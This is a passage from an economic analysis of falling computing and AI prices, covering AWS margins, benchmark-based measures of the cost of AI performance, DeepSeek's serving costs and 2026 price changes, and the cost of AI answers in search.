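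The study's weakest point is its timing. The iPhone came out in 2007 and its app store a year later, and free open-source software was improving over the same period. These changes also made it cheaper to start an online company or easier to reach customers, mostly in the same industries that AWS affected. The study can show that funding changed in those industries after 2006, but it can't cleanly separate the effect of rented servers from that of other changes. If investors also moved money into online companies from other industries, the gap between the industries AWS affected and the rest will overstate the overall rise in new companies.

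Cloud computing most clearly helped consumer apps and file storage services. Instagram, a photo-sharing app launched in 2010, ran on rented Amazon machines and had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. Dropbox started by keeping its customers' files on Amazon's storage service, so its storage bill grew only as customers added files. Most users of both services paid nothing, so buying servers for millions of them would have taken a lot of money before the founders knew whether anyone would stay.

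### Who kept the savings from the cloud

Amazon first published separate results for AWS in April 2015. They show that after the 2014 price cuts, AWS's sales slipped from $1.05 billion in the first quarter of 2014 to just over $1 billion in the second, and its operating profit, before the cost of share awards to staff, fell from $245 million to $77 million. Customers did not at first buy enough extra computing to make up for the lower prices, but a year later quarterly sales were 81% higher. Companies need time to move their software onto someone else's machines and to build things they wouldn't have built at the old price.

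The following figures come from Amazon's annual reports and are calculated after subtracting share awards. Amazon doesn't publish a gross margin for AWS, but it must be higher than the operating margin shown, because operating profit also subtracts the cost of engineers and sales staff.

| Year | AWS sales | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.6 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
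| 2015 | $7.9 billion | $1.5 billion | 19% |
| 2016 | $12.2 billion | $3.1 billion | 25% |
| 2018 | $25.7 billion | $7.3 billion | 28% |
| 2020 | $45.4 billion | $13.5 billion | 30% |
| 2022 | $80.1 billion | $22.8 billion | 29% |

AWS became more profitable while cutting its prices. Some of the later profit comes from accounting changes. In 2020 Amazon began spreading the cost of a server over four years instead of three, and in 2022 over five, which lowered its reported costs. But AWS's margin had already passed 25% before either change.

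Customers gained too. AWS sold $3.1 billion of services in 2013 and $12.2 billion in 2016. If all its prices fell as computing prices did, the services sold in 2016 would have cost about $19.5 billion at the prices of late 2013. The difference of $7.3 billion overstates customers' gain, since they would have bought less at the old prices. Counting only the saving on what they were already buying in 2013 gives $1.2 billion. The price cuts of those three years were therefore worth roughly between $1.2 billion and $7.3 billion to customers in 2016, compared with Amazon's profit of $3.1 billion. This range leaves out whatever customers had already gained by renting instead of owning.

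On the same assumption, customers bought about six times as much from AWS in 2016 as in 2013. That would imply a price elasticity of nearly four, which is far too high to be a response to price alone. Many customers were replacing their own machines. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that the value of servers sold to American companies fell by 11% a year between 2004 and 2016, so part of AWS's growth replaced server makers' sales.

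Competition did not eliminate the profits from renting out standard machines, even though one company's hour of computing is much like another's. AWS's own costs were falling, so it could cut prices without giving up its margin for long. Few other companies could afford to enter the market at a similar scale, since the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by 21% a year between 2010 and 2015, to roughly $50 billion a year. In 2018 Amazon still had nearly half of the world market for basic rented computing, and Microsoft, in second place, had about 15%.

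Leaving a cloud provider was also expensive. A company that builds its product around one provider's database and other special services has to rewrite software to move, and cloud companies charge for transferring data out, so switching is worthwhile only if it saves a lot of money. Dropbox was big enough to save that much. It moved most of its customers' files to its own equipment in 2015 and 2016, which cut its costs by nearly $75 million over two years, according to the prospectus for its 2018 share sale. By then it had about 500 million registered users. A start-up with a few thousand could not have justified building its own data centres to avoid paying Amazon's margin.

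## How fast the price of AI performance has fallen

Amazon's price for rented computing fell by about half between 2009 and 2016. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given exam score with an AI model has fallen by nearly half every three months.

One of these exams is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise measurements by the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that a model from OpenAI's o3 series, released on 31 January 2025, could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released just under 18 months later, scored as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. At those prices, the whole exam cost about $59 with the first model and 8 cents with the second.

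### The cheapest way to reach a score

The method is to choose a score and find the lowest price per question at which anyone could have reached it on each date. Zhu describes the search as covering different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Because this fixed-performance price is per question instead of per token, it includes the cost of the reasoning tokens that make list prices misleading.

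Suppose the target is a score of 75%. One model scores 82% at 12 cents a question, or 76% at 3 cents on its low-effort setting. A smaller model scores 74% at 1 cent, so the price of a 75% score is 3 cents. If the next version of the smaller model scores 75% at the same cost, the price drops to 1 cent, although no seller has changed a list price. Real prices sometimes fall suddenly like this too. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the cost changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

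Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. The price of achieving a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The fall was slower for game puzzles such as chess (39 to 43% a quarter) and faster for maths (50 to 52%). The measurements start in 2023, but Roodman and Bye say coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

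Prices fall fastest just after models first reach a given score, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. At that rate, a question that costs $1 would cost 1.3 cents a year later. Two years after models first reach the score, prices fall by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, which would take a $1 question to 21 cents. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level may be able to charge extra briefly, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

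The price in the GPQA example therefore fell unusually fast. At the average pace, it would have fallen 47-fold in 18 months. The actual fall was 725-fold, roughly what the initial pace would have given without slowing.

Roodman and Bye also compare AI with older technologies. A technology whose price falls six times more slowly takes six times as long to halve in price, so their ratios translate into these halving times:

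| Technology | Times slower than AI | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance | | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 13 months |
| Computing | 6 | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 5 years |
| Electricity (to 1973) | 54 | 15 years |

The price series for AI, computing and electricity cover different periods. TechSpot points out that the AI measurements begin in 2023, while the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series ends in 1973. The comparison is therefore between a few early years of AI and decades of the older technologies, and prices may fall fastest in a technology's early years.

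In Nordhaus's figures, the cost of calculation fell fastest between the 1970s and the 1990s, by about 40% a year. More recent data show a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, which cuts the price of a given amount of computing by a third each year. Better chips can therefore account for only a small part of a 13-fold fall in the price of AI performance.

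### Earlier estimates

Earlier studies put the annual fall anywhere from about twofold to 900-fold, mostly because they measured different things.

Zhu lists several estimates of how fast the price has fallen. In 2024 Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the cost of the same AI performance was falling about tenfold a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built a price index that covers many kinds of AI model and adjusts for their quality. The index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, a rate of about 2.4-fold a year.

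In early 2025 Epoch AI studied six benchmarks and found that the token price of reaching a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. In March 2023 GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 Microsoft's small model Phi-4 beat that score at 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted trend for matching GPT-4's score was a 40-fold fall in price each year.

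The fastest price falls were measured over short periods. GPT-4o scored 53% on the same exam in May 2024 at a price of $7.50 per million tokens, and seven months later Phi-4 matched that score for 12 cents. If that 62-fold fall continued at the same rate, it would reach roughly 1,000-fold in a year, but the data did not cover a full year. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls might not last.

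Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They measured the price of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data also begin in April 2024, after the first big price cuts. They too found that prices fell faster at newly reached scores. Among models in their highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, prices fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band.

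| Estimate | Published | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Models of equivalent performance | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | Early 2025 | Cheapest token price for a score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| OECD | 2025 | AI models of many kinds, adjusted for quality | 2.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark, at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
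| Roodman and Bye | September 2026 | Cheapest cost per question for a score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | November 2026 | Token prices of all models, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold |

### Why one market gives several answers

Most of these methods can give different results for the same market, so the 13-fold and 1.7-fold figures need not contradict each other. Suppose two models are on sale in January and two more arrive by July. Scores are out of 100 and prices are per million tokens.

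| Model | Score | January price | July price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $4 | $4 |
| B | 60 | $8 | $8 |
| C (new, small) | 60 | | $1 |
| D (new, flagship) | 70 | | $16 |

A matched-model index follows the price of each product over time, as statistical agencies usually do. The prices of A and B haven't changed, and C and D have no January price to compare with, so the index shows no fall.

A hedonic index, the method Byrne and colleagues applied to Amazon's virtual machines, here treats capability as the feature that explains the price. Ten extra points double the price. By that rule, A, B and D cost the same in July as their scores would have cost in January, while C cost an eighth of what its score would have cost. Averaged over the four models on a logarithmic scale, the price for a given score fell 41%.

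A buyer who only needs a score of 60 used to pay $8 and can now pay $1, so the price of that level of performance has fallen eightfold. But the price of the best model on sale has doubled.

Zhu applied the first two methods to 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, using a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year. The hedonic index, which adjusts for capability, fell by 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the whole fall in the hedonic index came from new models being more capable.

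The fall came in steps, with half of it in February and September 2025. New arrivals in those months included the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. Prices of existing models hardly moved. From January to July 2026 the hedonic index rose by 0.05, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28.

An earlier version of the paper reported a faster fall, 0.73 a year, because it included August 2026. Zhu took that month's prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived copies. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero, so the apparent drop came from the change of source. The November revision stops at July and so excludes any later price cuts.

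Averaging over every model on sale explains only part of the gap with Epoch AI's figure. Zhu also tracked the token price of the cheapest model available that was at least as capable as the median model of January 2025, and it fell by only 37% a year. When Zhu raised the threshold to the top quarter of models, the price fell by 57% a year. The period also matters, since Epoch AI's data include 2023 and 2024. Counting tokens per question matters too, because a newer model can reach the same score with fewer tokens.

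Zhu's main index may understate how far prices fell for the models people actually used, because it gives an obscure model as much weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage records on OpenRouter in 2025, a similar regression gives a sevenfold fall over the year, or about 21-fold if heavily used models count for more. The margins of error are wide and the data cover one year on one marketplace, but both rates are proportionally much closer to 13-fold than to 1.7-fold.

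### Why suspect exam scores change the answer

A model can score above its real ability on a benchmark if its training data included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Zhu's capability scale uses ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Zhu could check nine of them for problems, and six behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would cause this, but other differences between generations of models could too.

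Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models; the correlation between the rankings with and without them was 0.998. But a hedonic index also depends on the distances between models. Two sets of benchmarks can both rank model C above model B, with one putting C ten points ahead and the other only three points ahead. At the same price, C looks like much more of a bargain on the first set.

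The average capability of the models on sale rose by about one standard deviation a year, whether measured on all ten benchmarks or without the six suspect ones. A model one standard deviation better than another cost 2.7 times as much when capability was measured on all ten, but only 1.6 times as much when it was measured on the other four. The price index therefore fell faster with all ten benchmarks, because a year's improvement corresponded to a larger price difference.

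The scale has a second weakness, which is that some models have few scores and their capability is uncertain. Zhu tried three ways of dealing with this, and none is clearly right:

| Treatment of uncertain capability | All ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Draw many plausible values for each model | 40% a year | 29% a year |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the typical model | 53% | 30% |
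| Take each estimate at face value | 59% | 32% |

Every version shows a much faster fall than the matched-model 7%. But without the six suspect benchmarks, two of the three margins of error include a fall of zero.

### The cost of a finished task

To estimate the cost per task, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and ran the regression again. Three versions of this index gave annual changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, and all three margins of error include zero. Zhu has withdrawn the cost-per-task result that appeared in the first version of the paper.

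The problem is that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. If an update had made a model use 2,000 tokens on a task that used to take 1,000, its real cost per task would have doubled, but the index would not show the increase.

Using the same company's cost-per-task figures, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post by the software consultancy CatalystNeuro, reports that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. This is compatible with Zhu's result because the post tracks how cheaply a buyer can get a given level, while Zhu's index tracks the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's result also isn't evidence against Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because the per-task data cover only 14 of the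 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch AI's data.

### Why the average price paid stayed flat

Buyers on OpenRouter moved to better models in 2025. Demirer and colleagues scored the capability of those models on an index from 0 to 1, and found that the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and 0.44 by the end of the year. None of the ten most used models in December had existed in February.

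Sellers of closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer, make this kind of switch easy. They rarely change a model's price after launch. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. A new version usually costs about the same as the old one. Customers who moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, got a better model for nearly the same price, so the average price didn't reflect the improvement.

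The average price can also stay flat while some buyers move to cheaper models and others to more expensive ones. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens at $1 per million. A year later, they buy 80 million from a small model at 25 cents and 20 million from a flagship model at $4. They still spend $100, so the average is still $1 per million.

Many buyers also pass up the cheapest option, so the fixed-performance price is often lower than what most customers pay. In December 2025, open-weight models cost around 90% less than closed models with the same measured capability, but they supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may leave out things buyers care about, or that buyers may undervalue open-weight models because of worries about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

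### Why the best models haven't become steadily cheaper

For a mix of three input tokens to one output token, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo cost $15 that November and GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's early data. At OpenAI's list prices of late November 2026, GPT-6 Astra costs $20 per million tokens for the same mix, about half the price of the original GPT-4 but nearly three times the price of GPT-4o.

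Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted trends to 62 hand-collected launch and list prices. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. The estimate for flagships was 3.6 years, but the trend explained only 3% of the variation in their prices, so there was no clear steady fall. The fits for the other two groups are also weak. Du sorted models into groups partly by price, with flagships above $5 per million input tokens. A flagship whose price dropped from $6 to $4 would no longer count as one, which makes falling flagship prices harder to detect.

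Part of the explanation is pricing power. For a few months nobody else sells a model as good, and buyers who need the best will pay for it. Du cites OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which cost $15 per million input tokens. DeepSeek then offered its own reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents, and Du concludes that o1's higher price came from market power rather than higher costs.

Better scores also tend to take more computing. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks the more a user spends on running them. A developer can therefore gain a few points by having a model reason for longer. Harder tasks often need more steps as well, according to Epoch AI, and each step uses tokens. This is why Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose while the price of reaching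 any given score fell sharply. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix real software bugs.

### What an exam price leaves out

Most buyers don't need AI to answer multiple-choice questions, and Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. They describe their numbers as reasonably representative but not exact. Picking the cheapest model that reaches a given score also tends to favor models that are unusually good at that test. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, not just those with the best score for the money, they found that prices fell only about half as fast.

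On SWE-bench Verified, which is much closer to paid work, the data covered 21 prices for 19 models. The average price fall looked similar to the one on the science exam, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall at all. For work that doesn't resemble an exam, a 13-fold fall per year is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

Another objection is that investors are subsidizing AI prices. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested that adding AI companies' losses to their prices would make the curve much flatter. But a subsidy speeds up the measured fall only if it grows, and it would have to grow enormously to explain a fall this large. At 13-fold a year, prices fall 2,200-fold in three years. If sellers charged their full costs in 2023 and only half of them in 2026, the true cost fell 1,100-fold, or about 10-fold a year.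 If they charged only a tenth of their costs in 2026, it still fell sixfold a year. AI companies' losses also include the cost of training future models, which isn't a subsidy on the tokens they sell today.

Open-weight models provide a rough check on whether falling prices reflect falling costs, because the companies hosting them sell the same product as their rivals and have little reason to keep selling it at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight prices also fell quickly, though a little more slowly than closed-model prices. In one band of scores, closed models suddenly became much cheaper and open-weight models didn't, which suggests that competition or deliberate price-cutting caused that drop.

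Another reader, posting as Mira, objected that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who signs off the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. Retries alone don't change the rate. At a score of 75%, a correct answer cost 40 cents in January 2025 and about a twentieth of a cent in mid-2026, which is the same 725-fold fall. Checking slows the fall because people's time doesn't get cheaper along with the tokens, as with the insurer's claims. If an expert charges $1 to check each answer, the total cost per question, including the model, fell by 23%, from $1.30 to just over $1.00.

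Cheap answers can also reduce the amount of checking. Asking Luna each question 100 times would cost 4 cents per question, and the expert could check only the questions where the answers disagreed. If those were a quarter of the questions, the total cost would drop to 29 cents per question. This works only if disagreement is a good sign of error, and a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times.

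## DeepSeek and why running AI models became cheaper

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Anyone can download its models, and it has published more than most of its rivals about what they cost to run. Its prices fell partly because of engineering, but prices across the market also fell partly because sellers accepted less profit, or none. Customers can't tell from a price list how much of a price cut came from each.

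### The price war of 2024

In May 2024 DeepSeek began selling its V2 model for 14 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-4 Turbo. Much larger Chinese companies responded within weeks. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main Doubao model slightly below V2. Alibaba cut the input price of one of its Qwen models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in an interview that July that DeepSeek charged slightly more than its costs and that the bigger companies were losing money. Liang had an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that DeepSeek's engineering started the price war and its rivals' subsidies spread it.

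Du tested 60 dated prices for a change in how fast prices were falling and found the clearest one at the start of May 2024, with a p-value of 0.005. That p-value overstates the evidence because Du searched for the date with the strongest result, then used a test meant for a date chosen in advance. By the stricter standard for dates found by searching, the change narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold. OpenAI also launched GPT-4o that month at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, so the change can't be attributed to DeepSeek alone.

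### The sell-off of January 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1, and did about as well on many tests. DeepSeek had said V3's final training run used about $5.6 million of rented chip time. That figure excluded earlier research and failed runs, but many news reports treated it as the full cost of the model.

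On 27 January shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors reasoned that if good models needed so little computing, AI companies would buy fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, cited the Jevons paradox in reply, arguing that people would use far more AI as it got cheaper.

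Nvidia's data-centre sales rose by 75%, from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the sell-off to $62.3 billion in the same quarter a year later. The investors who expected sales to shrink were wrong. It is harder to say whether Nadella's explanation was right, because nobody knows how many chips companies would have bought if tokens had stayed expensive. Sales had risen by 93% the year before, before R1 could have affected them, and companies buy these chips for training as well as for inference.

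### What makes a token cheaper to produce

To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to fetch parameters from its memory and do arithmetic with them. Fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so engineers try to fetch less or serve more users with each fetch.

Mixture of experts reduces how much of a model must be fetched for each token. Engineers split much of the model into small sub-networks called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, which Du counts as an 18-fold saving in computation. That figure compares V3 with a model that uses all 671 billion every time, but a conventional model of the same quality could be much smaller. DeepSeek made a fairer comparison in its V2 paper, where V2 could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast as the company's earlier conventional model,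 which had 67 billion parameters and did worse on tests. Part of that speed-up came from V2's smaller attention memory.

The chips still have to hold every parameter, because the next token may need any of the experts. V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them to process input and 16 billion to produce output. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) estimates that the model needs a server with eight graphics chips (GPUs), whereas the previous version ran on two. This design is cheap per token only for a seller with enough customers to keep the whole server busy.

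Attention memory stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, so the chip doesn't have to recompute them at each step. In long conversations, it can fill the chip's memory. V2 compressed these results and needed 93.3% less space for them than the 67-billion-parameter model. V4.1 Flash needs 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as its predecessor. A server with 100 gigabytes free could therefore hold about 112 conversations of a million tokens each, up from 28, and spread its rent over four times as many customers.

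Engineers can also store each parameter less precisely, though rounding too far makes the model's answers worse. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, which would fill 568 gigabytes at 16 bits. DeepSeek's published version mixes 8-bit and 4-bit numbers and takes up 167 gigabytes, or 71% less.

Batching serves many users with the same fetch. By DeepSeek's figures from early 2025, one server with eight GPUs produced about 14,800 output tokens a second. Each user received 20 to 22 a second, so the server was working on roughly 700 answers at once. At $16 an hour for the server, output cost 30 cents per million tokens. If the server had produced only one answer at a time, at the speed each user received, output would have cost about $212 per million. This comparison exaggerates the gain, since a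 lone user could have had a faster answer, but it shows why a seller with few customers can't match a busy seller's cost per token.

Mixture of experts makes batching harder because each expert processes only a few of the tokens. DeepSeek solved this by spreading the experts over many servers, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each chip holds a few experts and handles the tokens that need them from a much larger pool of users. Large batches are easier still when customers can wait. Doubleword, which hosts open-weight models, charges 18 cents per million output tokens for immediate answers and 9 cents for answers within 24 hours, according to its undated price list, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

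Reusing cached input avoids most of the work of processing the same prompt again. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek served 56.3% of its input tokens from a cache on one day in early 2025. The share can be much higher for agents, as it was in the Kimi K3 coding runs.

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek released six such models alongside R1. The one with 14 billion parameters scored 69.7% on a 2024 competition maths exam, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself, and needed about a fiftieth of the memory. Small models can also improve without copying a large one. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that V4 Flash scored higher than the larger V4 Pro on independent tests in mid-2026 after further fine-tuning, with no change of design. V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and V4 Pro uses 49 billion, so buyers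 could get the better scores with about a quarter of the computation.

Epoch AI estimates that better chips account for only a small part of the fall in prices. Du attributes about 104% of the fall in costs to software and model design and −0.9% to hardware. The 104% is a residual, the part that the measured inputs couldn't explain, and Du had little data, so the exact split is unreliable. The separate savings also overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied together. For example, compressing attention memory saves money largely by making bigger batches possible.

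### DeepSeek's accounts

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published the traffic and computing costs of its V3 and R1 services over 24 hours. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the prices behind the calculation, which values every token at R1's rates:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
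| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. The service used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 GPUs, which cost $87,072 for the day at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each. The profit would be 545% of the cost, the figure most headlines used, or a gross margin of 85% of revenue.

DeepSeek acknowledged that its actual margin was lower, because V3 was priced lower than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got discounts at night. If every token had been billed at V3's standard prices of 7 cents, 27 cents and $1.10, revenue would have been about $281,000 and the margin 69%. DeepSeek didn't publish what share of its traffic came from paying customers. It would have covered the rent if 31% of its total traffic had been billed at V3's prices, or 15% at R1's.

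The assumed rent is reasonable. Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, puts long-term rents for the similar H100 chip at $1.75 to $2.50 an hour, which would give a theoretical margin of 86% to 81%. The number of chips matters about as much. DeepSeek used up to 2,224 GPUs at its busiest and moved idle ones to research and training at night, so the accounts include only the hours the service used. A company with no research to run at night would have had to pay for all 2,224 around the clock, adding 23% to the bill. The accounts also leave out staff and the cost of training the models.

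### Lower costs or lower margins

On these figures, DeepSeek spent an average of 11 cents to serve a million tokens that would have sold for 72 cents. A rival with the same costs and a 50% margin could charge 22 cents, or 69% less, without any improvement in engineering. Cutting the price from 72 cents to 11 cents, a 6.5-fold drop, would use up the whole margin. After that, the price could fall only as fast as the cost, unless the seller was willing to lose money.

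The accounts are also relevant to Du's conclusion that market power made o1 expensive. They show that a reasoning model sold at R1's price could bring in several times the cost of the chips. They don't show what o1 cost OpenAI to run, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size.

### The V4 price rise

DeepSeek launched its V4 models in April 2026, charging $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro. Gülen (2026) reports that the company cut V4 Pro's price by 75% within days, to 87 cents, at first as a temporary offer. DeepSeek made the lower price permanent in May, but on 16 August it raised the price to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times.

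On weekdays the peak rate applies from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. paddo (2026), in *The Token Price Became a Timetable*, points out that this is the Beijing working day with a lunch break, so American offices pay the off-peak rate all day. Peak hours make up 35 of the 168 hours in a week, and running a program continuously costs about 21% more on average than the off-peak price. DeepSeek also varied its prices by time of day in early 2025, when it took 50% off V3 and 75% off R1 overnight, Beijing time. But in August 2026 even the off-peak rate was more than double the old price.

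The smaller model followed a similar path. The coding job in the table uses a million tokens, of which 900,000 are cached input, 60,000 new input and 40,000 output. The August figures come from karozieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (2026) and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The September figures come from Yotta Labs.

| Price per million tokens, 2026 | Cached input | New input | Output | Coding job |
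|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, 5 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 2.2 cents |
| V4 Flash off-peak, from 16 August | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | 4.6 cents |
| V4 Flash peak, from 16 August | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | 9.2 cents |
| V4.1 Flash off-peak, from 10 September | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 3.6 cents |
| V4.1 Flash peak, from 10 September | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 7.1 cents |

When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1 Flash, it said the new design cost less to run and that it was passing on the savings. Prices were lower than in late August, but the coding job still cost 61% more off-peak than it had at the start of that month. Cached input returned to almost its old price, although it now took up a quarter as much memory. Customers did get a better model, which solved 74% of the problems in one software engineering benchmark on DeepSeek's own tests, compared with 54% for V4 Flash.

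DeepSeek told customers that the August change was meant to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to models, says DeepSeek was short of capacity and its cost per token hadn't risen. As evidence, it cites the limits on simultaneous requests per account, which were 500 for V4 Pro and 2,500 for V4 Flash. Peak pricing fits that explanation, since a surcharge moves work that can wait into hours when chips would otherwise be idle.

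### Many sellers of one model

Because V4's parameters are public and its licence allows commercial use, DeepSeek can't stop anyone else from selling it. A rival host doesn't have to recover the cost of training the model, only the cost of running it. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 22 providers of the August version on 3 October, with output prices ranging from $1.48 to $4.95 per million tokens. These are five of them, with the cost of the same coding job:

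| Provider | Cached input | New input | Output | Tokens per second | Coding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionstream | $0.088 | $0.149 | $1.48 | 27 | 14.7 cents |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | not measured | 13.9 cents |
| Novita | $0.033 | $0.99 | $2.97 | 76 | 20.8 cents |
| CoreWeave | $0.044 | $1.31 | $3.96 | 116 | 27.7 cents |
| Venice | $0.165 | $1.65 | $4.95 | 85 | 44.6 cents |

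Ionstream had the lowest output price but charged four times as much as DeepSeek for cached input, so it was slightly more expensive than DeepSeek for an agent. Some hosts can charge more because they are faster, and some customers will pay extra to keep their data away from a Chinese company. Lower precision explains little of the price differences, since the nine hosts that said they ran the model at 8 bits still had output prices ranging from $2.60 to $3.96.

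Competition hadn't driven every price down to cost, either. Eight hosts charged exactly DeepSeek's own peak rate for output, $3.96, and had probably copied it. A developer's price can guide what others charge for its model, at least while capacity is short.

Older versions give a better idea of what the models cost to run. DeepSeek stopped serving V4 Flash in September, but other hosts still sell it. On 4 December it cost 4.5 cents per million input tokens and 27 cents per million output tokens on OpenRouter, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). The article attributes the change to DeepSeek, but other hosts must have set the price, since DeepSeek no longer offers the model. The input price had nearly tripled the day before and then dropped back, so a single day's figure is a rough guide. Still, the output price is close to the 28 cents DeepSeek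 charged before its August price rise. If those hosts are covering their costs, the old price probably covered DeepSeek's too, and the August rise was a response to a shortage of chips.

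## Free AI answers in search and chatbots

DeepSeek charged developers by the token while its website and app were free. Most people who use AI pay nothing for it, so cheaper tokens affect them by changing how much companies can afford to give away. That also depends on how much advertisers and paying subscribers bring in for each free answer.

### The bill Google expected in 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft announced it was building OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and Google was preparing its own chatbot. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search, according to Inquirer Business (2023). The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Google had handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each. Answering all of them with AI at ten times that rate would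 have cost $66 billion, more than Alphabet's net income of nearly $60 billion.

Google did not need to answer every search with AI, since someone who types "Wikipedia" only wants a link. In Morgan Stanley's scenario, AI answered half of all searches in 50 words each, which added $6 billion to Google's costs, or 0.36 cents per answer.

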